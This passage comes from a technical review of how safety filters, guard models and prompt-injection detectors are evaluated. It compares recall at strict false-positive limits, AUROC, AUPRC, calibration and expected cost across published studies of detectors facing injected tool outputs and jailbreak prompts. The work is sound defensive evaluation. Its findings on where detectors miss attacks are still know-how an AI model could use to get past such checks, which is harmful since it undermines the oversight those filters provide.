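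On the safety tests, the average of the two modes had the highest recall at a 1% false-positive rate for three of the five chat models. For the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, it reached 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for direct verdicts, so the researchers' claim that the average consistently matches or beats the better mode is slightly too strong. Averaging also requires running both modes on every item.

Liu and colleagues average over several chains of reasoning instead. A single run gives the probability of a violation after one particular chain r, but the model might have written many others. With q for the content and the policy, the probability they want is

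P(violation given q) = average over chains r of P(violation given r and q)

On one moderation task, averaging four sampled chains raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over the model's default output. A single sampled chain raised it by 0.03, so averaging contributed only about 0.02. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that read images, gives some indirect support for using several samples. It found that reasoning usually made token probabilities a worse guide to correctness, but made agreement across samples a better guide in all 16 comparisons.

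Changing the prompt worked much better on another of Meta's tasks. Liu and colleagues had the model give a first decision, answer more specific questions about the content and then give a final decision. Recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59%, while AUPRC rose from 0.77 to 0.89, so a reader who saw only AUPRC would have missed most of the improvement.

The Apple researchers also tried telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On one test set of chatbot prompts, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Across the test sets, recall was still higher when the model gave its verdict directly, without reasoning.

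### Stated confidence and rescaling

Asking a model how sure it is usually works worse than reading its label probabilities. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 without reasoning, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 10.0% on the safety tests, compared with 30.6% for label probabilities under the same prompt. With reasoning, the two methods were close, at 15.5% for stated confidence and 16.8% for label probabilities. Recall with stated confidence was zero on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with it.

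The two kinds of score mostly rank items similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. The Apple researchers blame the failure on the stated numbers being too coarse, which gives many items exactly the same score. If 3% of benign items share the highest score, a threshold can only flag all of them or none. A 1% limit on false positives means it must flag none, so the filter also misses every harmful item with that score.

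Temperature scaling can't raise recall at a 1% false-positive rate either. This common way of rescaling scores divides each score's log-odds by a constant, which pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* suggests that poor calibration may explain weak results at strict limits and proposes testing the method. Temperature scaling could make a fixed threshold such as 0.5 more sensible, but with two labels it leaves the items in the same order, and recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on that order.

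### Injection detectors at strict limits

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani et al., 2025) re-tested existing prompt-injection detectors on about 24,000 items, including ordinary chatbot conversations. PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the benign items at its default threshold of 0.5. More than 60% of those false alarms had scores above 0.999, so raising the threshold to 0.999 still left 1.8% of benign items flagged. Reducing the false-positive rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, where recall was 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on its own test data.

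| | AUROC | Recall at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| FLAN-T5-large, trained by Jacob and colleagues | 0.985 | 55.6% | 46.3% | 40.6% | 35.7% |
| FLAN-T5-base, trained by Jacob and colleagues | 0.971 | 70.7% | 62.9% | 34.7% | 20.8% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard, another existing detector, but lower recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.05%. Its recall is higher at 0.1%. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard beats PromptGuard at low false-positive rates, which is true at three of the four rates they tested.

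The two FLAN-T5 models were trained on the same data. The larger one has the higher AUROC, but the smaller one's recall is 15 percentage points higher at a 1% false-positive rate. At 0.1%, the larger one has higher recall. Jacob and colleagues' main detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, has an AUROC of 0.998 and recall of 94.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. It has higher recall than the existing detectors and those built on smaller models at every false-positive limit. A version of the same detector trained on a quarter of the data has a lower AUROC (0.991) but slightly higher recall at 0.05% (50.7% against 47.5%).

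They chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure recall, and they write that they should have used separate validation data. This makes every detector look somewhat better than it would in deployment, where nobody has labelled the traffic in advance and false-alarm rates can drift.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, from May 2026, compares simpler detectors on four test sets. The researchers trained each detector three times on different splits of the data and averaged the results. Their F1 is the mean of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts. Among the detectors they built, the one with the best F1 on each test set was never the one with the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

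| Test set | Benign prompts | Best F1 | Best recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 40 | RoBERTa with rules: 0.954 (DeBERTa: 0.935) | DeBERTa: 74% (RoBERTa with rules: 56%) |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 | DeBERTa: 0.753 (RoBERTa with rules: 0.750) | RoBERTa with rules: 46% (DeBERTa: 34%) |
| Injections and benign prompts that resemble them | 339 | Word frequencies: 0.808 (DeBERTa: 0.731) | DeBERTa: 35% (word frequencies: 23%) |
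| Standard injections | 1,993 | Sentence embeddings with rules: 0.730 (RoBERTa with rules: 0.637) | RoBERTa with rules: 12% (sentence embeddings with rules: 6%) |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers fine-tuned as classifiers. The "rules" match wording such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Sentence embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

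The ranking in the third row also changes between AUROC and recall. The word-frequency model has the higher AUROC (0.923 against 0.878), but DeBERTa has higher average recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and the word-frequency model is ahead again at 10%. This change is weak evidence because recall at 1% had a standard deviation over the three training runs of 19 points for DeBERTa and 9 for the word-frequency model, so a gap of 12 points could easily be luck.

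The reversal in ranking on standard injections is much better supported, because the gap is more than 5 points and both standard deviations are about 0.6. But neither detector catches more than an eighth of the attacks at that false-positive limit.

### How many benign items a strict limit needs

These spreads support a serious objection to recall at a low false-positive rate, which is that it depends on a handful of benign items. A 1% limit allows three false alarms on 339 benign prompts but none on 40, as in the first row of the table, so "recall at 1%" there is recall at zero false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms on 40 benign prompts could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 7%.

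The number of benign items needed follows from a short calculation. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent benign items is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, an evaluator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 / f

Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 benign items with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. For a rate below 1%, about 300 with no false alarms are enough. None of the four test sets in the injection study has 3,000 benign prompts, so none could confirm a rate below 0.1%, even for a perfect detector.

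The same uncertainty affects thresholds. If an evaluator sets a threshold to allow 10 false alarms in 1,000 benign items, the true rate at that threshold is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. With three in 339, the range is about 0.2% to 2.6%. Two detectors compared "at 1%" may therefore have quite different true rates. Jacob and colleagues' limit of 0.05% allows at most 12 false alarms, even if all of their 24,000 items were benign, so PromptGuard's fall from 9.4% to 1.5% between the last two limits depends on very few items.

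The CovidQA result also depends on a few answers. QwQ-32B's rates there are all multiples of 0.2%, which implies 500 supported answers, so a 1% limit permits five false alarms. Without reasoning, its recall climbs from 26.6% at that limit to 63.2% at 3%, so a few unusual answers could change the 26.6% figure a lot. With reasoning, recall at 3% is still far higher, at 93.2%, so the advantage of reasoning on this test set is more certain than its size.

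AUROC is steadier because it uses every pair of harmful and benign items, but it doesn't measure recall at a low false-positive rate. A better way to steady the recall estimate is to collect more benign items, which is much easier than collecting more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues could set thresholds at a 0.1% false-positive rate because they used a large public collection of conversations. Evaluators can also publish the uncertainty, as *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* does with intervals from 1,000 random resamplings of its test data.

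### Partial areas

A partial area under the ROC curve is a compromise between scoring the whole curve and scoring a single point. The evaluator measures the area only up to a chosen false-positive rate and divides it by that rate, which gives the average recall over all false-positive rates from zero to the chosen one. This score excludes thresholds that nobody would use, and it depends less on any single benign item than recall at one false-positive rate does.

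Partial area under the ROC curve can settle a comparison in which the ranking keeps changing with the false-positive rate. If we join the published points for PromptGuard and InjecGuard with straight lines, starting from zero, average recall over false-positive rates up to 1% is about 11% for PromptGuard and 14% for InjecGuard. InjecGuard also has the larger partial area up to 0.5% and up to 0.1%, although PromptGuard has higher recall at exactly 0.1%.

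The range of false-positive rates used to average recall can still change which option scores higher. For the large versions of Filter C and Filter D, average recall at false-positive rates up to 1% is zero for C and 80% for D. Up to 10%, it is 80% for C and 81% for D, and up to 20%, it is 90% for C and 82% for D. C takes the lead once the range extends past about 10.6%. The ranking also reverses for Lynx-8B with and without reasoning. Between 1% and 5%, its average recall is about 51% with reasoning and 53% without. Between 1% and 15%, it is about 64% with reasoning and 62% without.

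A partial area also gives every limit in its range the same weight, much as AUROC does over the whole plot, which assumes something about how much each kind of error matters. It is most useful when a company knows roughly how strict it has to be but hasn't fixed a limit on the false-positive rate. Once the company fixes one, the filter's recall at that limit can be well below its average over the range. Filter C's recall averages 90% over false-positive rates up to 20%, but at a limit of 1% it catches nothing.

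## How test sets differ from real traffic

Test sets for safety filters often contain about as many harmful items as benign ones. Real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests, which can reverse a ranking of filters even if each one keeps the recall and false-positive rate it had in the test. Those rates can also change, because users send different harmless requests from those in the test or because a filter's scores drift after its threshold is set.

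### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and Filter A and Filter B keep their usual rates.

| Per million requests | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 70 |
| False alarms | about 50,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.19% | 6.5% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

B has the higher accuracy and F1 on this traffic, although A led on both in the balanced test. A still catches 25 more harmful requests than B, but it raises about 2,000 extra false alarms for each one. Accuracy is also useless as a guide here, since a filter that flags nothing would score 99.99%, higher than either filter.

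The prevalence at which the order changes follows from the rates. With prevalence p, A's higher recall saves 0.25p errors per request and its higher false-positive rate adds 0.049(1 − p). A is more accurate when

0.25p > 0.049(1 − p)

which means a prevalence above 16.4%. Setting the two F1 formulas equal gives a crossing at 12.0%. Between those two values, A has the higher F1 and B the higher accuracy.

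The order by recall or by false-positive rate can't change in this way, because neither formula contains p. Precision does contain it, but the order by precision is fixed too. With r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the odds that a flag is right are

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / f]

Prevalence multiplies every filter's odds of a correct flag by the same factor, so the filter with the larger ratio of recall to false positive rate (r/f) has the higher precision. This ratio is 19 for A and 700 for B, so B has the higher precision at any prevalence, as long as the thresholds stay fixed.

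*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 items, a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%. Precision is 60% when half the items are positive and 33% when a quarter are, while accuracy stays at 60%. Accuracy is constant only because the classifier is right equally often on positive and negative items. Filter A is also right equally often on both, so its accuracy is 95% at any prevalence.

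When 100 requests per million are harmful, more than nine in ten of even B's flags are wrong. For half of its flags to be right, B would need a false-positive rate of about 0.007%. Confirming a rate that low would require about 43,000 benign items with no false alarms, by the 3/f rule in the previous section.

### Citation checkers at 54% and at 2%

In an example from outside safety, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026, *HALLMARK*) tested tools that look for hallucinated citations, which are references that a language model made up or got wrong. In their main test of 1,119 references, 54% were hallucinated. They also calculated precision for a hallucination rate of 2%, which they consider realistic for papers submitted to a conference. The last column below shows F1 scores calculated here from their published rates.

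| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at 54% | Precision at 2% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.893 | 10.4% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.890 | 10.7% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.766 | 4.0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 0.627 | 16.3% | 0.24 |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 0.347 | 9.4% | 0.13 |

Of the 12 language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 at 54% prevalence and the highest at 2%. It overtakes the two Claude models when prevalence falls to about 6%. Its lead at 2% is fragile because the table excludes the 3% of references that Gemini left undecided. If each of those counts as a flag, its F1 at 2% drops to 0.194, compared with 0.192 for Opus 4.7.

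Kim and colleagues write that a benchmark's ranking holds at any prevalence. The odds formula shows that this is true for precision, but it is not true for F1, although they do advise comparing F1 only within one test set. The lowest false-positive rate doesn't guarantee the highest precision either. The DOI lookup, which only checks whether a reference's identifier exists, raises the fewest false alarms but catches so little that its precision is below that of three of the models.

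The 2% figure may well be too high. An audit that Kim and colleagues cite found fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference, or 1.1%. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of references that were fabricated was presumably much lower. If 0.1% of references were fabricated, fewer than one in a hundred of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right.

### The dispute over AUPRC

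AUPRC changes with prevalence because precision does. Saito and Rehmsmeier explain that a filter that scores items at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test but far above chance on one with 1% harmful items. The row of ten requests in the first section had an AUROC of 0.88 and an AUPRC of 0.90. If each benign request were replaced by 100 with the same score, the AUROC would still be 0.88, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.61.

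The ranking of filters by AUPRC can also change with the share of harmful requests. Suppose Filter E scores 5 of every 1,000 benign requests above all the harmful ones, and the other benign requests below them. Filter D, from the previous section, scores 80% of harmful requests above every benign one and scatters the other 20% randomly among the benign ones. On a balanced test, E has the higher AUPRC (0.97 against 0.94), but if only 1% of requests are harmful, D's is much higher (0.81 against 0.45). E has the higher AUROC in both cases (0.995 against 0.90). *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, found low agreement between AUPRC and AUROC rankings on many networks when absent links outnumbered real ones by ten to one. It warns that conclusions from balanced tests may be wrong.

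Many researchers recommend AUPRC whenever positives are rare. They argue that when benign items far outnumber positives, even a large number of false alarms barely raises the false-positive rate, so a ROC plot can look excellent while most flags are wrong. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide, still calls AUROC deceptive under severe imbalance for this reason.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue that ROC curves don't mislead when positives are rare. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 items with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it didn't remove the effect, which depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. In their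 view, the ROC curve leaves out no information, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from it. They trace the opposite belief to an aside in a paper by Davis and Goadrich, which offered no numerical demonstration.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Take the score t of each harmful item as a threshold, and let f(t) be the false-positive rate there and q(t) the share of all items that score above it. Averaging over the harmful items gives

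AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of f(t) / q(t)

At a strict threshold, q(t) is small, so dividing by it makes false alarms there count for more. In the row H H H b H b H b b b, a benign request (b) sits just ahead of a harmful one (H) in two places. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92, but swapping the higher-scoring pair raises the AUPRC by 0.040, while swapping the lower-scoring pair raises it by 0.024.

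McDermott and colleagues conclude that the decision to use AUPRC should depend on whether mistakes near the top of the ranking are worse than mistakes further down, and that imbalance alone doesn't justify it. In their simulation with two groups, one 5% positive and the other 1% positive, repeatedly choosing the model with the best AUPRC made the ranking within the 1% group worse. A developer who selects a filter by AUPRC could similarly neglect a language or topic in which harmful requests are especially rare.

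AUPRC's emphasis on the top of the ranking suits a filter that blocks users, although the critics are right about the mathematics. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), which screens for a rare heart condition, uses AUPRC as its main metric for this reason, while accepting that the values aren't comparable between datasets. But the emphasis is much weaker on a balanced test, where Filter E came out ahead on AUPRC just as it did on AUROC. A test with realistic prevalence would fix that, but *Resolving power* (2023) notes that small, heavily imbalanced samples give imprecise precision-recall curves. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate focuses on the top of the ranking without depending on prevalence, and the evaluator can then calculate precision for any plausible prevalence. Richardson and colleagues similarly suggest a partial area up to a false-positive rate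 of 10%, but that limit is far too loose for a filter that blocks people.

### Which harmless requests are in the test

A false-positive rate depends on which benign items are tested, because some are much harder than others. *PIDS-Bench* measured this for prompt-injection detectors. Its benign prompts include ordinary ones, 872 on topics such as security and system prompts, and 600 that resemble attacks. The researchers picked the 872 from public collections and wrote the 600 themselves. The table gives averages over five training runs at a threshold of 0.5.

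| Detector | F1 on the main test | False positives: ordinary | Security topics | Written to resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DeBERTa is the best detector on ordinary prompts and on security topics, but the simple word-frequency model does much better on benign prompts written to resemble attacks. If those prompts made up more than about 21% of a company's benign traffic and ordinary prompts the rest, the word-frequency model would raise fewer false alarms than DeBERTa overall. The share is probably far lower for a general chatbot, but it might be that high for a tool used by security researchers.

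The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a particular product. If 1% of its benign requests are about security, DeBERTa would flag about 1.5% of all benign requests, and if 10% are, it would flag about 4.3%. *PIDS-Bench* warns that its stress tests don't predict a deployed false-positive rate unless the company knows how common such language is among its users. Companies can weight the results by their own mix of traffic when each kind of benign prompt has a separate rate, an approach Google DeepMind also uses.

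Vocabulary seems to cause much of the problem. A simple keyword matcher in the study flagged no benign prompts and only 3.5% of attacks on the main test, yet it flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. Changing the threshold doesn't help much. None of the three detectors had a setting that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 with at most 10% false positives on security topics, and the lowest average false-positive rate among them was 22.6%. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the harmless stress-test prompts scored above 0.9, so these were high-confidence mistakes, like those of the reasoning models in the previous section.

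Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers wrote, but most false alarms remained on prompts from public collections. A developer who trains and tests on the same kind of difficult prompt will therefore overestimate the improvement.

The age of the items can also matter. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, it wrongly flagged 41% of real references from 2021 to 2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, most likely because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake.

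People sometimes disagree about which items are benign. Kim and colleagues built a rule-based checker for hallucinated references and a two-stage version that passes undecided cases to a language model. The two-stage version scores better if every wrong detail counts as a hallucination. If a real paper cited with wrong details doesn't count, flagging it is a false positive, and the rule-based checker scores better.

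### Training on the benchmark

AI agents get much of their text from tools, such as calendar entries, product records and confirmation messages. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 injection detectors on this kind of text, using three benchmarks. For AgentDojo and τ-bench, which are simulated agent environments, Liu generated tool outputs by replaying the correct tool calls with and without planted attacks. The third benchmark, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The false-positive rates below are at default thresholds, and recall is at a 1% false-positive rate on each benchmark.

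| Detector | False positives: ordinary text | False positives: AgentDojo | Recall: BIPIA | Recall: AgentDojo | Recall: τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
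| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

ProtectAI v2 raises far fewer false alarms than Qualifire Sentinel on web pages, emails and software documentation, but about 30 times as many on AgentDojo's tool outputs. PIGuard classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. Because a single task involves several tool outputs, its false alarms would have interrupted 60% of harmless tasks.

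PIGuard has by far the best recall on BIPIA and almost the worst on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the rank correlation between recall on those two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It was only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With so few detectors, a moderate correlation could still exist, but a buyer couldn't rely on it. False-positive rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67.

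PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. When Liu tested PIGuard on the other half, recall fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%, so memorised attacks can't be the only reason recall was high. PIGuard seems to have learned what BIPIA inputs containing attacks look like. Splitting a benchmark into training and test halves is normal practice, but the test score measures how well a detector handles more of the same material. Liu notes that a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai used BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects this type of attack effectively.

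A second comparison supports this explanation. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to make the small difference meaningful, but a large benefit from training on the attacks would probably have been visible. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool responses, had the best recall on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between those benchmarks and the parts of Horizon-Labs' training data that could be inspected.

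Some of these numbers are rough. The AgentDojo comparison has 585 benign outputs, so limiting false alarms to 1% allows only five. In τ-bench, Liu chose where to plant the attacks. Neither problem could explain a fall from 95% to 2%.

### Thresholds after a model update

A company that tests on its own traffic can still get the wrong false-positive rate if the scores change later. Probes are especially prone to this because they read the internal activations of a language model that its developer may replace. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then switched to an updated language model without changing the probe or the threshold.

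The worst case was an update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Recall rose from 40% to 79%, so a developer who tracked only recall would have seen a large improvement. When the threshold was reset to flag 1% of benign prompts again, recall was 35%, slightly lower than before the update.

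AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same but more benign prompts cross the threshold. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations increases that rate to about 15%. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Predictions that used both the average and the spread were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false-positive rate in 90% of 63 comparisons, compared with 73% for predictions that used the average alone.

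The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the study's 18 main comparisons. Eight of those were among the first nine, which mostly compared a base model with a chat model made from it. The other nine were mainly updates to existing chat models, and the rate at least doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. Most companies would face changes more like these updates, although the data and prompt format also differed between the two groups. The one large fall, between two versions of Mistral's chat model, is more dangerous than a rise because users wouldn't complain about it. Recall fell too, from 74% to 37%, while AUROC only went from 0.978 to 0.973.

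The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons when thresholds were set for a 1% rate, but in only five of them when thresholds were set for 5%. In the other five, the increase was fairly modest even with the 1% thresholds, to between 2.1 and 3.2 times the old rate. An update can also affect one kind of benign prompt more than another. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, false alarms rose by only 17% on the main test set but more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't.

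The remedy needs no new labels. The company keeps a set of benign prompts, scores them again after each update and moves the threshold until it flags 1% of them. This brought the false-positive rate back to within about 2% of its target, on average, in each of the first nine comparisons. However, the stored set must be free of harmful prompts. With ten high-scoring harmful prompts among 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

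Companies that rent a model through an online service may not know when its behavior has changed. Kim and colleagues ran the same citation test in May and September 2026 and found that Opus 4.7's false-positive rate had risen from 7.2% to 15.4%. Opus 4.7 had a higher F1 than Sonnet 4.6 in May and a lower one in September, though the September difference was too small to matter. Changing the wording of the prompt also moved a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points on 150 references, but it barely changed how the models ranked.

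### Scores as probabilities

Some companies set a threshold by treating a guard model's score as a probability, for example by blocking anything scored as at least 90% likely to be harmful. This works only if the scores are calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. The smallest average gap for any guard was 14 percentage points on prompts and 11 on replies. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

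The ranking depended heavily on the dataset. Of the six guards tested on prompts, Llama-Guard had the smallest calibration gap on OpenAI's moderation data (9 points) and WildGuard the largest (34). On the harmful requests in HarmBench, WildGuard had the smallest gap (6) and Llama-Guard the largest (68). Differences in strictness probably explain much of this reversal, because a guard that flags readily will look better calibrated on a set of harmful requests than one that rarely flags anything.

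A high F1 doesn't guarantee calibrated scores either. On prompts that used jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards), WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 but a calibration gap of 35 points. Most of that gap must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence, although the paper's general finding is overconfidence. An F1 of 0.928 on harmful prompts means at most 13.4% of verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points.

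A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on a test set becomes miscalibrated when the prevalence of harmful items changes. Suppose that 99% of items scored 0.99 on a balanced test are harmful, which makes the odds 99 to 1. If only 100 requests per million are harmful in real traffic, the odds shrink by a factor of about 10,000, and a request with the same score has only a 1% chance of being harmful.

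## The costs that each metric assumes

Expected cost is a metric that includes an explicit judgement of how bad a missed harmful request is compared with a false alarm. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that every statistical learning course teaches it but machine-learning papers rarely use it. The more common metrics also weigh the two errors against each other, but their formulas fix the weights, so people may use these metrics without knowing what weights they have assumed.

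### The formula and a break-even point

Let c, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of a false alarm, and let 1 − c be the cost of a miss. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f, the expected cost per request is

c(1 − p)f + (1 − c)p(1 − r)

The first term is the share of requests that are false alarms, multiplied by the cost of each. The second is the same product for misses. The cost ratio, (1 − c)/c, is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If c is 0.01, the ratio is 99.

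Flores, Schiff and colleagues base *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* on this formula, which they derive from a 1922 model of weather warnings. Acting on a warning costs C whether or not the storm comes, and a storm that catches people unprepared costs L. Even with perfect forecasts, people would pay C for every storm, so a miss adds only L − C. Dividing by L gives a cost of c = C/L for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss.

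On the traffic from the previous section, where 100 requests per million are harmful, Filter A prevents 25 more misses than Filter B but adds 48,995 false alarms. Filter A is therefore better only if one miss is worse than about 1,960 false alarms (48,995/25). This break-even point falls as harmful requests become more common, to about 19 false alarms if 1% of requests are harmful and to 0.2 on a balanced test, where half are.

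The formula also determines the best threshold for a filter with calibrated scores. If a request has probability q of being harmful, the expected cost is c(1 − q) for blocking it and (1 − c)q for letting it through. Blocking has the lower expected cost when q is greater than c, so the best threshold is c. A company that considers a miss as bad as 1,960 false alarms should block any request with more than about a 0.05% chance of being harmful.

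### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. It equals one minus twice the expected cost when c is 0.5.

Accuracy on a balanced test gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-positive rate. In real traffic, the cost formula weights them equally only if a miss is as bad as (1 − p)/p false alarms, which is 9,999 when 100 requests per million are harmful. Anyone who picks Filter A for its accuracy on a balanced test is therefore acting as if missing one harmful request were as bad as blocking about ten thousand harmless ones. That could be right for some harms, but it should be a deliberate choice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make a similar criticism of the Youden index (recall minus the false-positive rate). Choosing a threshold to maximise the index implies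 that the best threshold equals the prevalence.

The cost ratio in F1 depends on the score itself. The section on F1 showed this for batches of items, and Lipton and colleagues proved the matching result for thresholds: if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half that best F1. With a best F1 of 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, so a miss counts as 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 false alarms. In general, the cost ratio is

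2/F1 − 1

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold never exceeds 0.5 and a miss never counts for less than a false alarm. The weight of a miss relative to a false alarm rises as F1 falls, from 1.5 at an F1 of 0.8 to 3 at 0.5 and 19 at 0.1. On traffic with 100 harmful requests per million, Filter A's very low F1 means that one more catch would make up for about 530 more false alarms, compared with about 16 for Filter B. Comparing the filters by F1 therefore applies very different exchange rates to the same traffic, which nobody would do deliberately.

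The best decision about one item can also depend on the other items in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. To maximise F1, a classifier should flag it if every other item is less likely to be positive. But if the item is in a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold for flagging is about 1/3 and the classifier should let the item through. A user whose request has a 10% chance of being harmful would find it odd that the decision depended on what other people had asked.

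Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 metrics by two standards: whether a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score, and whether the metric either measures purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. F1 was the only metric that failed both. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against the whole F-beta family. In that family too, the cost ratio changes with the score and equals (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1.

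### Brier score and log loss

Two other metrics, the Brier score and log loss, average the expected cost over every possible cost ratio. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a filter's score and the true label, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a benign one. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the filter gave to the correct label. Lower is better for both. Researchers often use them to train models, but Flores and colleagues argue that they are also good for comparing finished models.

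The argument relies on results that go back to 1966. Suppose a company treats the scores as probabilities and always sets its threshold at c. The Brier score is then twice the average expected cost, with every value of c from 0 to 1 weighted equally. (The theorem in the main text omits the factor of two, which the proof in the appendix includes, but this doesn't affect rankings.) Log loss gives each value of c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so cost ratios between 10 and 100 get the same total weight as those between 100 and 1,000.

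The Brier score weights all values of c equally, so 80% of the weight goes to cases where neither error is more than nine times as bad as the other. Half goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 1% to cases where a miss is worse than 99 false alarms. This weighting is a poor match for a filter against rare but serious harm.

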